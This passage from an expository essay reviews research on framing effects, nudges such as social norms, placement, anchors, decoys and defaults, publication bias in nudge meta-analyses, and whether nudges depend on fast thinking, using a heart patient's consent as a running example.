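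Information leakage therefore explains a good deal when someone describes a single thing, such as a player, a team or the heart patient's operation. It explains much less about the disease problem, where both programmes are described in the same frame. Even if the word "saved" signals optimism, it is unclear why that should favour the sure programme over the gamble, and McKenzie and colleagues concede that nobody has shown that it does. The lung-cancer study has the same problem, because surgery and radiation shared a frame. The physicians' results are also hard to explain this way, because those who knew the usual outcomes of lung-cancer treatment should have had less use for hints, although doctors in other specialties might not have known them.

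### "200" or "at least 200"

David Mandel, another psychologist, proposed an explanation that fits the disease problem better. People often use a number to mean a minimum. Someone who says she has $20 for a taxi is not lying if she has $25. If people read Programme A as saving *at least* 200 and Programme C as leaving *at least* 400 to die, they are no longer equivalent. A may turn out better than the gamble's average, and C may turn out worse. Someone who simply wants as many survivors as possible should then choose A in one version and D in the other.

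In tests published in 2014, Mandel asked 147 people how they had understood figures such as "400 people will die", with no mention of the other 200. 64% said "at least" and 30% said "exactly". Yeo reports this finding in *Framing effects from misleading implicatures*, a paper on how doctors present treatments, along with the important criticism that people who have just made a choice may pick whichever reading makes it look reasonable.

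In the other test, Mandel changed the sure option to say "exactly 200" or "exactly 400". If the effect depends on people reading the number as a minimum, this change should remove it. With the original wording, 58% chose the sure option for gains and 26% for losses. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. The gap halved, but with only about 38 people in each group, the reduction could have been due to chance.

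In *Exactly* (2013), Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the test with about 98 people in each group and reported a strong framing effect even with the word "exactly". They add that their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used "exactly" in a classroom version for years. In his two most recent classes, 63% of students chose to save 200 lives for sure and 25% chose to let 400 people die. Yeo notes that other attempts to replicate Mandel's result also failed. Reading the number as a minimum may be enough to produce a framing effect, but the effect also seems to occur without it.

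Mandel was nevertheless right that the standard problem describes its options unevenly. It gives both possible results of the gamble, but for the sure programme it mentions only the 200 people who live and omits the other 400. In 1995 Kühberger gave people the whole result, "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved", and the framing effect disappeared. Several later studies found the same, though most were small.

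*Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) tested this with 1,697 American adults. Each made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. DeKay varied which parts of each option's description they read. The table illustrates four of the versions with the numbers from the original problem.

| What people read | Chose the gamble (gains) | Chose the gamble (losses) |
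|---|---|---|
| Standard wording | 23.8% | 47.5% |
| Both options in full | 25.0% | 34.9% |
| Standard sure option; gamble without the chance that nobody is saved, or that nobody dies | 36.7% | 29.6% |
| Standard sure option; gamble with *only* the chance that nobody is saved, or that nobody dies | 11.3% | 82.3% |

The last two rows are a problem for prospect theory. An outcome of zero has no value in the calculation above, so leaving it out should make no difference. But omitting it removed the usual effect, and stating only that outcome produced a gap of 71 percentage points. Mandel's account predicts both results. If people read every incomplete description as a minimum, "at least 200 saved" and "at least a one-third chance that 600 are saved" both sound better than they are, and the two exaggerations cancel out. When the description of the gamble includes only the chance that nobody survives,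 the sure option sounds better than it is and the gamble sounds worse.

But perhaps people compare how good or bad the options sound, a simpler idea that makes the same predictions. "200 people will be saved" is purely good news, while the full gamble mixes good news with bad.

The second row counts against both explanations. Full descriptions leave nothing to fill in and give each option the same mixture of good and bad, so the frame should have no effect. It still moved choices by about 10 percentage points, compared with 24 for the standard wording. The only model that accounted for the remaining effect assumed that "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved". DeKay had not committed to that model before collecting the data, but it also fitted the results of an earlier experiment. Incomplete descriptions seem to explain more than half of the effect in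 the disease problem, and sensitivity to how the words sound may explain much of the rest.

Framing effects with money support the same conclusion. Researchers can give people $6 and let them risk losing some of it, or offer them the same final sums as winnings. Kühberger and colleagues found the usual framing effect with both real and imaginary payments, provided the sums were not too small. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that anyone takes a sure amount in a money gamble to mean "at least" that amount.

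### Error or reasonable inference

Some choices that fit prospect theory are plainly errors. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions at once. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people, 73%, took the sure gain and gambled on the loss, while 3% did the opposite. Adding up the results gives:

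- the popular pair: a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760;
- the unpopular pair: a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750.

The popular pair is $10 worse whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined sums to another 86 people, all of them chose the better pair. No hint from the speaker can justify the popular choice. McKenzie and colleagues accept that it is an error, but doubt that people often face such carefully matched gambles in ordinary life.

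They do not accept that every framing effect is an error. One reason is that frames can leak information. They also argue that invariance assumes people have complete preferences, meaning that for any two options, a person prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Real preferences may be vaguer. Someone may think a hat is worth between $10 and $20 without having an exact price in mind. In the disease problem, she may care both about guaranteeing some survivors and about giving everyone a chance, without a settled view of which matters more. Whichever option the wording then leads her to choose, her choice doesn't go against her values.

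Kahneman claimed that people who show framing effects wish they didn't. That would be strong evidence of error, since they would be failing by their own standards, but he and Tversky reported no data on it. In 1993, Deborah Frisch reported that among people whose answers to the disease problem had changed with the frame, 69% in one experiment and 47% in another agreed that they should have treated both versions alike. In a more recent experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, participants considered a patient whose doctor could say either that a treatment cures 80% of patients or that 20% remain sick. Just over half thought it was in the patient's interest to let the doctor's wording influence her. People can approve of a bad inference, but these results undermine the claim that people generally wish framing hadn't affected their choices.

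The philosopher Eric Chwang takes the opposite view. In *Consent's Been Framed* (2015), he calls framing effects "paradigmatically irrational" and argues that they threaten a patient's consent to treatment in the same way as ignorance does. He considers the objection that words such as "survival" and "mortality" may change what people value, but replies that it is irrational for values to change just because of the words someone has recently seen. His argument is persuasive if the words carry no information and the patient already has a settled preference, but McKenzie and colleagues deny that either can be assumed.

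The dispute affects what would help the heart patient. If the comforting figure led her into an error, seeing the death rate beside it might correct her. If she took the surgeon's wording as a sign that his results were better than usual, she reasoned well but could still be misled, because a surgeon with worse results than his colleagues could also truthfully say that 90 in 100 patients survive. Adding that 10 die would help little, because she needs to know how many die with other surgeons. Or she may have no settled preference between a risky operation and life with a failing heart. Then she has made no error and may have drawn no inference, but the surgeon's choice of words has helped to decide whether she has the operation.

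## Social norms, placement, anchors and the overall size of nudge effects

The heart patient's surgeon could also influence her without changing the survival figures. He could mention that most of his patients choose the operation, or put the leaflet about it on top of the pile. Charities, shops and governments use similar techniques, and they also suggest numbers and add options that hardly anyone will take. Psychologists link each technique to a particular heuristic, but most of the techniques also give people information or remind them of something. Researchers disagree about how much nudges of any kind change what people do.

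### What the neighbours do

The best-studied social-norm nudge is a letter about energy use from the American company Opower. The letter compares a household's energy use with that of 100 neighbours who have a similar floor area and the same type of heating, and gives advice on saving energy, according to *Opower*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials. *Social norms and energy conservation* (Allcott, 2011) analysed trials covering about 600,000 American households, some of which received the letters. The letters reduced energy use by 2.0% on average, about as much as a short-run rise of 11 to 20% in the price of electricity would.

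The usual explanation is a heuristic called social proof, which means using what most people do as a guide to what one should do. But the letter also includes the household's energy use, practical tips and a reminder that energy costs money. The reminder clearly matters, because savings fade between letters even though people are unlikely to forget within a fortnight that their neighbours use less. In J-PAL's *Reducing energy and water use through information and social comparisons*, households cut their use substantially for a week or two after each letter and then went back to normal. Allcott's 2009 working paper, on a trial with 80,000 households in Minnesota, also found that savings faded between letters when the company sent them only once a quarter.

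Some of the saving lasts much longer. Households that stopped getting letters after two years lost only 10 to 20% of the effect each year. Brandon, Ferraro and colleagues (2026), in *Do The Effects of Nudges Persist?*, found out why by tracking electricity use in nearly 140,000 homes after the residents moved away and the letters stopped. The letters had reduced use by 2.1% before the move, and 52% of that saving remained under the new residents. The researchers attribute this part, about 1.1 percentage points, to equipment such as efficient light bulbs and draught-proofing, and the other 1.0 to the old residents' habits. This assumes that the letters did not affect who moved out or in, and that the equipment stayed behind.

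Fitting a door sweep weeks after reading a letter is hardly a snap reaction. Voting and charitable giving involve no equipment that would keep the behavior going once installed, which may also explain why similar comparisons have no lasting effect on them.

The letters still save electricity, though only a little. *Home Energy Reports Deliver Real Savings* (2026), by the American energy-efficiency organisation ACEEE, gives average savings of 0.31% to 2.29% in evaluations published in 2023 and 2024. The evidence for social-norm messages about health is weaker. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* pooled 89 studies and found a small benefit, which disappeared after a correction for unpublished results.

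### Within reach

Placement nudges rely on people taking what is nearest or most noticeable. Van Gestel, Adriaanse and de Ridder (2020), in *Beyond Discrete Choices*, offered 134 people at a university alumni event a chocolate for filling in a questionnaire. Some chose from three kinds and others from nine, each in its own bowl. For half of the participants, the researchers moved one bowl closer. With three kinds, 65% took the chocolate from the nearer bowl, compared with 38% when the same bowl stood level with the others. With nine kinds, the figures were 24% (7 of 29 people) and 15% (5 of 34). Those counts are small, so the difference with nine kinds is weak evidence on its own.

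People probably didn't choose the nearer bowl to save effort, because every bowl was within arm's reach. The nearer bowl may have caught their attention, or its position may have served as a tie-breaker, since half the participants didn't know the brand and 84% said they had no preference beforehand. People could also have guessed that the hosts were recommending it. The researchers refilled the bowls so that a half-empty one would not look popular.

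The evidence is less consistent when people do have preferences. Van Gestel and colleagues describe an experiment in which people offered apple slices and popcorn ate more of whichever was closer, although they liked popcorn better. In another, moving M&M's closer led more people to eat them, but moving raisins closer made no difference. Even so, making healthy food easier to reach seems to do more than labelling it, according to a meta-analysis described in *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*.

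### Suggested numbers

An anchor is a number that pulls a later estimate towards it. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman describes an experiment at a San Francisco science museum. Some visitors had to say whether the tallest redwood was more or less than 1,200 feet high, and others whether it was more or less than 180 feet. Everyone then gave a best guess. The average was 844 feet after the high number and 282 after the low one. Kahneman measures the strength of the anchor by dividing the difference between the guesses by the difference between the anchors:

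(844 − 282) / (1,200 − 180) = 562 / 1,020 ≈ 55%.

An anchoring effect of 0% means the anchor had no influence, and 100% means people repeated the number they were given. Kahneman reports a similar effect on donations. People asked how much they would give to protect seabirds from oil spills offered $64 on average when the question mentioned no amount. The average was $20 when researchers first asked whether they would give $5, and $143 when they first asked about $400.

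Tversky and Kahneman originally explained anchoring as a heuristic in which people start from the number and adjust until they reach a plausible answer, usually stopping too soon. Adjusting takes effort, so this would be slow thinking. Kahneman later added a fast process, in which a high number brings very tall trees to mind and makes a high estimate feel right. People may also take the number as a hint, because a museum would be unlikely to ask about 1,200 feet if that height were absurd.

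Anchors do not work only as hints. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, before asking what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guesses were 25% and 45%, respectively, although the number on the wheel was irrelevant to the question. When a charity suggests $400, however, donors may reasonably infer that other people give about that much, and the seabird experiment cannot separate this inference from the effect of the number itself.

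### An option nobody wants

A decoy is an option added to make a similar one look better. In the early 1990s Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky offered people a choice between $6 and an elegant pen, and 36% took the pen. They offered others the same choice plus a second, clearly less attractive pen. Only 2% took the second pen, but the share choosing the elegant one rose to 46%.

People find it easier to compare two pens than to compare a pen with money. The heuristic is to favour whichever option wins the easy comparison, which also gives the chooser a reason she can state. If people already knew how much they valued the pen and the money, adding an option they did not want should not have made the elegant pen more popular. But someone who knows little about pens may also sensibly infer from the decoy that the elegant one is a good pen.

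Decoys may matter less in shops than in price tables. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found that decoys worked when every feature was given as a number, such as a price and a quality rating, but usually failed when people tasted the products or saw photographs of them.

### Techniques that failed

Many Labs, a large replication project published in 2014, tested 13 psychological effects on more than 6,000 people. It replicated anchoring but not two examples of social priming, the idea that a faint reminder of a concept changes what people do without their noticing. The researchers found that pictures of money and of the American flag had no effect on political and social attitudes. In the most famous priming study, from 1996, students who had unscrambled sentences containing words linked to old age walked away more slowly. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues timed a larger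 group with infrared sensors in 2012 and found no such effect unless the experimenters expected one. Kahneman had told readers of his 2011 book that they had no choice but to believe priming results, but in 2017 he wrote that he had placed too much faith in small studies.

Some of the research behind nudges used in public policy also proved unreliable. A 2012 paper reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign at the top instead of the bottom. The original researchers failed to replicate the result in 2020, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after other researchers showed that data in one of its experiments were fabricated. Brian Wansink, whose studies of plates, packaging and cafeterias inspired many food nudges, left Cornell after the university found that he had committed research misconduct, including falsifying data.

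### Published effects and complete records

In *The effectiveness of nudging* (2021), Mertens, Herberz and colleagues combined more than 440 effects from over 200 publications. After a data correction, the average effect was 0.43 standard deviations, roughly enough to raise the share of people choosing an option from 50% to 67%. Defaults and other changes to how options are arranged had larger effects than information or reminders. Mertens and colleagues warned that the true average was probably lower, because small studies reported suspiciously large effects.

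That pattern is a sign of publication bias. Researchers are more likely to write up a study that found a clear effect, and journals are more likely to publish it. The published average therefore overstates the real one, because it leaves out many studies that found small or unclear effects.

In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared the results of every trial run by two American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies, with those of trials in academic journals. They left out defaults. The figures below for numbers of trials, group sizes and uptake come from their 2020 working paper.

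| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| **Trials** | 26 | 126 |
| **People** | About 505,000 | More than 23 million |
| **Median number receiving each nudge** | 484 | 10,006 |
| **Uptake without the nudge** | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| **Average increase** | 8.7 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points |

Small trials make publication bias worse. According to DellaVigna and Linos, the typical academic trial could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more. This implies a standard error of about 6.3 / 2.8 = 2.25 points, so a result counted as statistically significant only if it exceeded

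1.96 × 2.25 ≈ 4.4 points.

If the true effect was 1.4 points, only about 9 in 100 such trials would pass that threshold, all by luck, and their average estimated effect would be about 5.5 points. If journals published only these trials, readers would think the nudge was four times as effective as it was. A typical nudge-unit trial could detect an effect of 0.8 points, so finding an effect depended much less on luck.

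In the published version of their paper, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. Academics more often approached people in person, for example, while the nudge units usually sent letters or emails.

A few bad studies also inflated the academic figure. In *Meaningless Means #2* (2022), a post on their blog Data Colada, Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn checked the largest effects. The top three came from one Swedish supermarket, where a researcher dressed as an employee talked to shoppers about organic bananas. The study compared sales with the previous week's, so shoppers were not randomly assigned. When DellaVigna and Linos dropped the invalid results, the academic average fell from 8.7 to 6.4 points.

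The measured effect of a nudge also depends on what a trial counts as success. Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Nudges*, examined 123 trials and found larger effects where researchers measured a narrow outcome over a short period. They then followed patients who had received text reminders from a Californian hospital system to get a COVID-19 vaccine. After four weeks, the reminders had raised vaccinations at the hospital system by 2.8 percentage points, but vaccinations anywhere in California by only 1.0. After eight weeks, the statewide difference was 0.05 points, which could have been due to chance. The reminders mostly changed when and where people got vaccinated. Saccardo and colleagues also found weaker effects among people with little initial motivation to act.

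### The dispute over the average

Nobody has complete records for the studies that Mertens and colleagues pooled, so their critics estimated the missing results statistically. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, combined several models of how studies go missing, giving more weight to those that best predicted the data. This reduced the estimated average effect from 0.43 to 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, reached similar estimates, between −0.01 and 0.08.

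Maier and colleagues' results are less definite than their title. Overall, the data were about equally likely whether or not nudges had an average effect, so they didn't settle whether there was one. For nudges that only provide information, the data were 34 times as likely if there was no average effect as if there was one. But when Maier and colleagues used only the most precise result from each study, the overall average rose to 0.11, with weak evidence of an average effect.

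Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the near-zero average depends on the models' assumption that the true effects of different nudges form a symmetrical bell curve. Since 91% of the effects in the data are positive, a curve centred near zero implies that researchers hid a great many studies in which nudges backfired. Alternatively, most nudges may do very little, a few may do a lot and hardly any may backfire. The published results alone cannot show which account is right.

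This is a good objection to the claim that nudges do nothing. Replication Index also calculates that, in the model used by Maier and colleagues, nudges that work in the intended direction have an average true effect of 0.26. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because any bell curve centred on zero has a positive half, and the average of that half increases with the width of the curve. A policymaker choosing a nudge does not know in advance which half it will fall in.

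Newer evidence has narrowed the dispute but not settled it. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions*, cite an average effect size of 0.23 for preregistered studies, in which researchers commit to a method before they see the results. Hu and colleagues (2025) combined 14 earlier meta-analyses covering 1,638 studies. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that they found an average of 0.27, which barely changed under one correction for publication bias but fell to 0.004 under another. They caution that such corrections can go too far.

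The nudge-unit trials provide a check that does not depend on guessing which results went unpublished. Their rise from 17.2% to 18.6% is about 0.05 standard deviations on the scale that Mertens and colleagues use, close to the estimate by Maier and colleagues. An average near zero is therefore about right for the letters and emails that governments usually send, but it would be a poor forecast of the effect of a default.

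### Averages of unlike things

In *Meaningless Means #1* (2022), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn argue that no single figure for the effect of nudging means much, corrected or not. They looked up the largest and smallest effects on food choice in the data collected by Mertens and colleagues. The largest, 3.08 standard deviations, came from a cafeteria that sometimes served 50% more pasta for the same price, and customers ate more when served more. Barbara Rolls, who worked on that study, told them it involved no nudge. The smallest, −0.24, came from an online experiment in which a menu listed vegetarian dishes in a separate section, and fewer people chose them. The average of the two effects is 1.42, which would mislead anyone planning either change.

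Even the effect size of 3.08 is partly an artifact of measurement. Replication Index points out that many customers finished their pasta, so the amounts they ate hardly varied, and dividing by such a small variation produces a very large effect size. For calories in the whole meal, the effect size was about 0.80.

Szaszi and colleagues estimate that 95% of nudges have effects between −0.92 and 1.08. They compare this with a sleeping pill that adds 8 minutes a night on average, but might add 108 minutes or take away 92. Some nudges backfire. In one study they describe, patients who received a ready-made appointment for a colonoscopy were less likely to attend than patients who had to book one themselves.

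The effects of nudges can still vary widely when a review covers only one subject. *Enhancing goals of care discussions* pooled studies of nudges that encourage clinicians to talk with patients about what the patients want from treatment. On average, the nudges multiplied the odds of such a conversation by 4.17, but the multiplier expected in a new setting ranged from 0.37, a substantial fall in the odds, to 46.74.

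### From the average to one decision

A nudge with a small average effect can still determine what some people do. If 1,000 people receive a typical nudge-unit letter, about 186 act, compared with about 172 who would have acted without it. If the letter put nobody off, 14 people acted because of it, or about 8% of those who acted. In the pension example, the default accounted for 370 of the 860 workers who stayed enrolled, or 43%.

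These percentages matter for consent because they give the chance that someone who agreed after a nudge would not have agreed without it. When the chance is 8%, the nudge is usually not the reason for a person's agreement. But the totals don't show who the 14 are, and their agreement needs the same scrutiny as the 370's. Fourteen is also a net figure. If the letter persuaded 40 people and annoyed 26 others into refusing, the total would be the same, but the letter would have changed 66 decisions.

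The size of an effect also doesn't show how the nudge produced it. A reminder may change many decisions by helping people do what they already intended, while a misleading anchor may change only a few by distorting people's judgment. The average effect of millions of government letters is a poor guide to how a conversation with a surgeon will affect a patient. In the lung-cancer study, rewording the figures had a far larger effect than the average letter does. If the heart patient's surgeon tells her that most of his patients choose the operation, the effect on her will depend on how much she trusts him and how undecided she is.

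## Whether nudges depend on fast thinking

Nudges are usually explained as working through fast thinking. If that is right, they should have more effect on people who are distracted or in a hurry, and less on people who are thinking hard. Researchers have tested this mostly with defaults and framing, and have found different results for each. But the prediction makes sense only if there are two kinds of thinking, which some psychologists deny.

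### Do the features of fast thinking go together?

The psychologists David Melnikoff and John Bargh want their colleagues to stop sorting mental processes into two types. Fast thinking is usually described as quick, taking little effort, and happening without awareness, intention or control. In *The Insidious Number Two* (2018), they argue that nobody has shown that these features occur together, that there are good reasons to think they don't, and that the features are themselves incoherent. A skilled typist, for example, has only some of the features. She types quickly and with little effort, but she does it on purpose and can stop whenever she likes.

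Pennycook, Wim De Neys, Evans, Stanovich and Valerie Thompson (2018) replied that Melnikoff and Bargh were attacking a view that specialists had already given up. A dual-process theory needs only one feature that separates the two types of processing. Evans and Stanovich define Type 2 processing by its use of working memory and treat slowness, consciousness and correct answers as only "typical correlates". They think critics who demand that all the features always appear together are attacking a straw man.

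Melnikoff and Bargh answered that a defining feature cannot predict anything if it is uncorrelated with every other feature. They also quoted papers in which four of the reply's five authors had described fast thinking as quick, undemanding or unconscious. The quotations are awkward for the reply, but Evans and Stanovich accept that the features are imperfectly correlated, and researchers could measure how strongly. The claim about prediction is too strong. If slow thinking needs working memory, then giving people something else to remember should disrupt their slow thinking, however long it takes.

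The reply affects which experiments on nudges are worth running. If working memory defines slow thinking, the most direct test of whether a nudge depends on fast thinking is to load people's working memory while they choose. Time pressure is a less direct test, because speed is only correlated with the type of thinking. Checking whether people notice a nudge is even less informative, since a person can be aware of a process that doesn't need working memory.

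### Can fast thinking reach the "slow" answer?

De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, accepts that people sometimes answer at once and sometimes deliberate, but he rejects what he calls "exclusivity", the assumption that some answers are available only to System 2. In one of his examples, people win a prize if they draw a red marble from one of two trays. The small tray holds 10 marbles, 1 of them red, and the large tray holds 100, 9 of them red. The small tray gives the better chance, 10% against 9%, but many people prefer the large one because it has more red marbles. On the traditional account, System 1 can only count red marbles, so anyone who chooses the small tray must have used System 2 to work out the proportions.

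Some evidence supports this account. People who solve such problems tend to take longer and to score higher on tests of cognitive ability. People also do worse if they have to hurry or remember something else, but the loss is often small. In a large study of many classic problems, Lawson, Larrick and Soll found that these constraints cut accuracy from 62% to about 52%. Most people who could solve the problems could still do so when they had little chance to deliberate.

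Two-response experiments test exclusivity more directly. Participants first give whatever answer comes to mind, usually under a short deadline, while holding an unrelated pattern in memory, or both. They then see the problem again and take as long as they like. People who finish with the correct answer to the bat-and-ball problem have usually given it the first time, contrary to Kahneman's claim that people who solve it first think of the wrong answer, 10 cents. Fewer start with a wrong answer and correct it on reflection. Researchers have found the same with moral dilemmas and decisions about sharing money.

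A defender of exclusivity can object that people deliberated a little before their first answer. De Neys points out that shorter deadlines and harder memory tasks typically don't change the results. He concedes that no experiment can rule out this objection, because dual-process theory doesn't specify how many seconds of thought count as deliberation.

If De Neys is right, we cannot infer that a nudge led someone into a mistake just because it worked through fast thinking. The heart patient's immediate reaction to the survival rate could match the conclusion she would reach after studying the figures for an hour.

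De Neys's other objection concerns the switch between the systems. In the standard account, System 2 starts when System 1's answer conflicts with its own. But System 2 has no answer until it has started, so it would already have to be running for the conflict to be detected. Some theorists suggest that System 2 always monitors at a low level. But if low-level monitoring is enough to find the better answer, that answer doesn't require hard thinking. Others suggest that both systems always run in parallel, which would waste effort on easy questions and delay the fast system's answer until the slow one had finished.

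De Neys proposes instead that System 1 produces several intuitions and compares their strengths. If two intuitions have strengths *I*₁ and *I*₂, each between 0 and 1, the person's uncertainty is

*U* = 1 − |*I*₁ − *I*₂|.

She starts to deliberate when *U* passes a threshold and stops when *U* falls below it. The table shows this for two imaginary heart patients, using invented strengths for their intuitions and a threshold of 0.75. In both cases the surgeon's reassuring wording strengthens the intuition in favour of the operation by 0.3.

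| | Accept | Refuse | *U* | Does she deliberate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Undecided patient, neutral wording** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Yes |
| **Undecided patient, reassuring wording** | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | No |
| **Reluctant patient, neutral wording** | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | No |
| **Reluctant patient, reassuring wording** | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Yes |

The same wording stops the undecided patient from deliberating and prompts the reluctant one to start. De Neys offers this as a working model, in which deliberation doesn't have to correct anything, because people may only look for arguments that support what they already feel. But if something like this model is true, the claim that nudges work because people don't deliberate could be true of some patients and not others.

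### Defaults under load and under deliberation

If a default works only because people fail to deliberate, asking them to think carefully should weaken it. Occupying their working memory with a task should strengthen it, because they have less capacity left to override it. The second prediction is less certain, because the task would not affect people who were not going to think hard anyway. A default that relied entirely on fast thinking might therefore have the same effect with or without the task.

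Van Gestel and colleagues (2020), in *Do nudges make use of automatic processing?*, tested both predictions in preregistered experiments. They asked British adults to imagine they had just rented a newly built apartment. The landlord offered 14 green amenities, such as a smart thermostat and low-flow toilets, for £2 to £8 a month each. Half the participants saw a list with nothing ticked and could add what they wanted. The other half saw everything ticked and could remove what they didn't want in return for a lower rent.

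In the first experiment, 840 people saw a pattern of dots for 1.6 seconds before they read about the apartment, and had to reproduce the pattern after choosing. Some saw four dots in a straight line, and others saw five scattered dots, which they found much harder to remember. People who started with everything ticked ended up with 11.75 amenities on average, compared with 5.60 for those who started with nothing ticked. The harder pattern made no detectable difference to this gap. Among people who started with everything ticked, Van Gestel and colleagues could rule out an effect of the harder pattern larger than 0.3 standard deviations, which is less than one amenity.

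The second experiment used the same list with 372 new participants. Half read an instruction to think "carefully and thoroughly", take as much time as they needed and expect to give at least three reasons. Van Gestel and colleagues expected this to weaken the default, but it did not. People with pre-ticked lists chose an average of 11.06 amenities, and the others chose 5.45. Those told to deliberate did choose fewer amenities overall, averaging 7.80 compared with 8.76 for the rest.

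The published averages also give a rough idea of what happened in each group. People told to deliberate changed an average of 4.08 boxes from the way they had found them. Let *x* be the number of amenities chosen by deliberators who started with nothing, and *y* the number kept by deliberators who started with all 14. If the groups were of equal size, then

(*x* + *y*) / 2 = 7.80 and (*x* + 14 − *y*) / 2 = 4.08, so *x* ≈ 4.9 and *y* ≈ 10.7.

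The same calculation for the people who had no instruction, who changed 4.26 boxes, completes the table.

| | Nothing ticked | Everything ticked | Effect of the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No instruction** | 6.0 | 11.5 | 5.5 |
| **Told to deliberate** | 4.9 | 10.7 | 5.8 |

The difference between 5.5 and 5.8 could easily be due to chance, but it is certainly not the reduction that the usual explanation predicts.

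A default can therefore influence both people who are too busy to think about it and people who are thinking about it. The result with load fits the idea that defaults act on fast thinking. The result with deliberation is hard to reconcile with the idea that defaults work only when slow thinking is absent. It is easier to explain if people treat a default as advice or find more reasons in its favour, because careful thought need not remove either influence. Van Gestel and colleagues conclude, reassuringly, that people with less mental capacity are not more vulnerable to defaults, but by the same evidence, people who think hard are not much less vulnerable.

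The main weakness is that nobody had to live in the apartment or pay the rent. The instructions also told people to think about the amenities, and they may never have thought about why the landlord had ticked the boxes. That could explain why Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Ruth Pogacar did weaken a default in 2016, using an earlier version of the same list. Their default had less effect when people first had to state their own preferences. Making people take longer did not weaken it, so what people think about seems to matter more than how long they think. Steffel and colleagues traced the difference to more balanced reasoning, much as Dinner and colleagues had found that a default loses most of its effect when people begin with the reasons against it.

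### Framing when time is short

Time pressure does strengthen framing effects. Guo, Trueblood and Diederich (2016), in *Thinking Fast Increases Framing Effects in Risky Decision-making*, gave 195 students a series of choices about imaginary money. In a typical round, a student received $78 and could settle for $20 of it or take a gamble with a 26% chance of keeping it all and a 74% chance of losing it all. The gamble was worth about $20 on average. The sure option was worded "Keep $20" in half of the rounds and "Lose $58" in the other half. Sometimes students could take as long as they liked, and sometimes they had one second.

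Guo and colleagues then ran two smaller experiments with real payments. The table shows how often people chose the gamble.

| | "Keep" | "Lose" | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **195 students, no limit** | 40% | 59% | 19 |
| **195 students, 1 second** | 31% | 65% | 34 |
| **13 students, no limit** | 53.7% | 66.3% | 13 |
| **13 students, 1.25 seconds** | 49.4% | 67.5% | 18 |
| **52 students, 3 seconds** | 57.9% | 61.7% | 4 |
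| **52 students, 1 second** | 51.4% | 65.1% | 14 |

The gap grew in every experiment when people were hurried. In the largest experiment, the on-screen instruction changed along with the deadline. It was "Respond Quickly" in the hurried rounds and, for most students, "Maximize Your Money" in the others. In the smaller experiments, people had the same goal throughout, and the gap still grew.

Guo and colleagues take this as support for the view that framing comes from a quick, intuitive system, but they acknowledge that a single process could also produce it. Roberts, Teoh and Hutcherson (2021), in *Time to Pay Attention?*, developed such an explanation. They repeated the experiment while a camera tracked where people looked, and analysed the eye movements of 40 students. Under time pressure, students' eyes went more strongly to signs of reward, and they decided after taking in less information.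 According to Roberts and colleagues, these changes may be enough to explain the stronger framing effect. On this account, a student who sees "Keep $20" and presses the button before looking properly at the gamble is more influenced by the word "keep" because she has read less of the page, not because an emotional system has overpowered a rational one.

The result also may not extend far beyond the laboratory. Students with no deadline took 2.1 seconds on average, so the experiment compared quick choices with very quick ones. In 1993 Ola Svenson and Lehman Benson used a much longer limit of 40 seconds and found that time pressure made framing effects smaller. A patient may have a week to think about an operation, far longer than participants took to choose in these experiments.

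In *Memory reflected in our decisions*, Corbin, McElroy and Black (2010) studied 86 people and found clear framing effects in those with high working memory capacity but not in those with low capacity. If framing effects came from too little slow thinking, the people with more capacity should have resisted them better. Corbin and colleagues suggest that these people take in the details of a problem more fully, including those that mislead them. In *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) asked half of their participants to justify their choices and still found substantial framing effects. Haste can make framing effects worse, but giving people time and asking them for reasons does not reliably prevent them.

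### Other nudges

In their review of nudgeability, de Ridder and colleagues looked for the same pattern across a wider range of nudges. Moving an item closer had the same effect whether or not people had mental capacity to spare. People with depleted self-control were no more drawn than others to the middle option in a row. Providing sugar tongs to make snacks harder to pick up worked equally well whether or not people had something else on their minds.

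In two further studies, a nudge offset a disadvantage in making healthy choices. Hungry people chose less healthily than people who had eaten, but not when a message said that most others preferred the healthy option. Shoppers with poor self-control chose less healthily than other shoppers, but not when the food carried traffic-light labels. Both nudges gave people information, and neither looks like a trick that works only on inattentive people.

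De Ridder and colleagues conclude in their review that nudges do not depend on System 1. That is a reasonable summary of the experiments, but many of them show only that researchers didn't detect a difference. Van Gestel and colleagues calculated that 16 participants would be enough to detect the effect of their default, but that detecting a 20% reduction in that effect would take at least 336. A study can therefore be large enough to show that a nudge works but far too small to show that distraction changes how well it works. The review also doesn't cover unpublished studies, and van Gestel, who led the default experiments, co-wrote it. In addition, most researchers compared distracted people with people who were merely not distracted, and who may not have deliberated even though they could.

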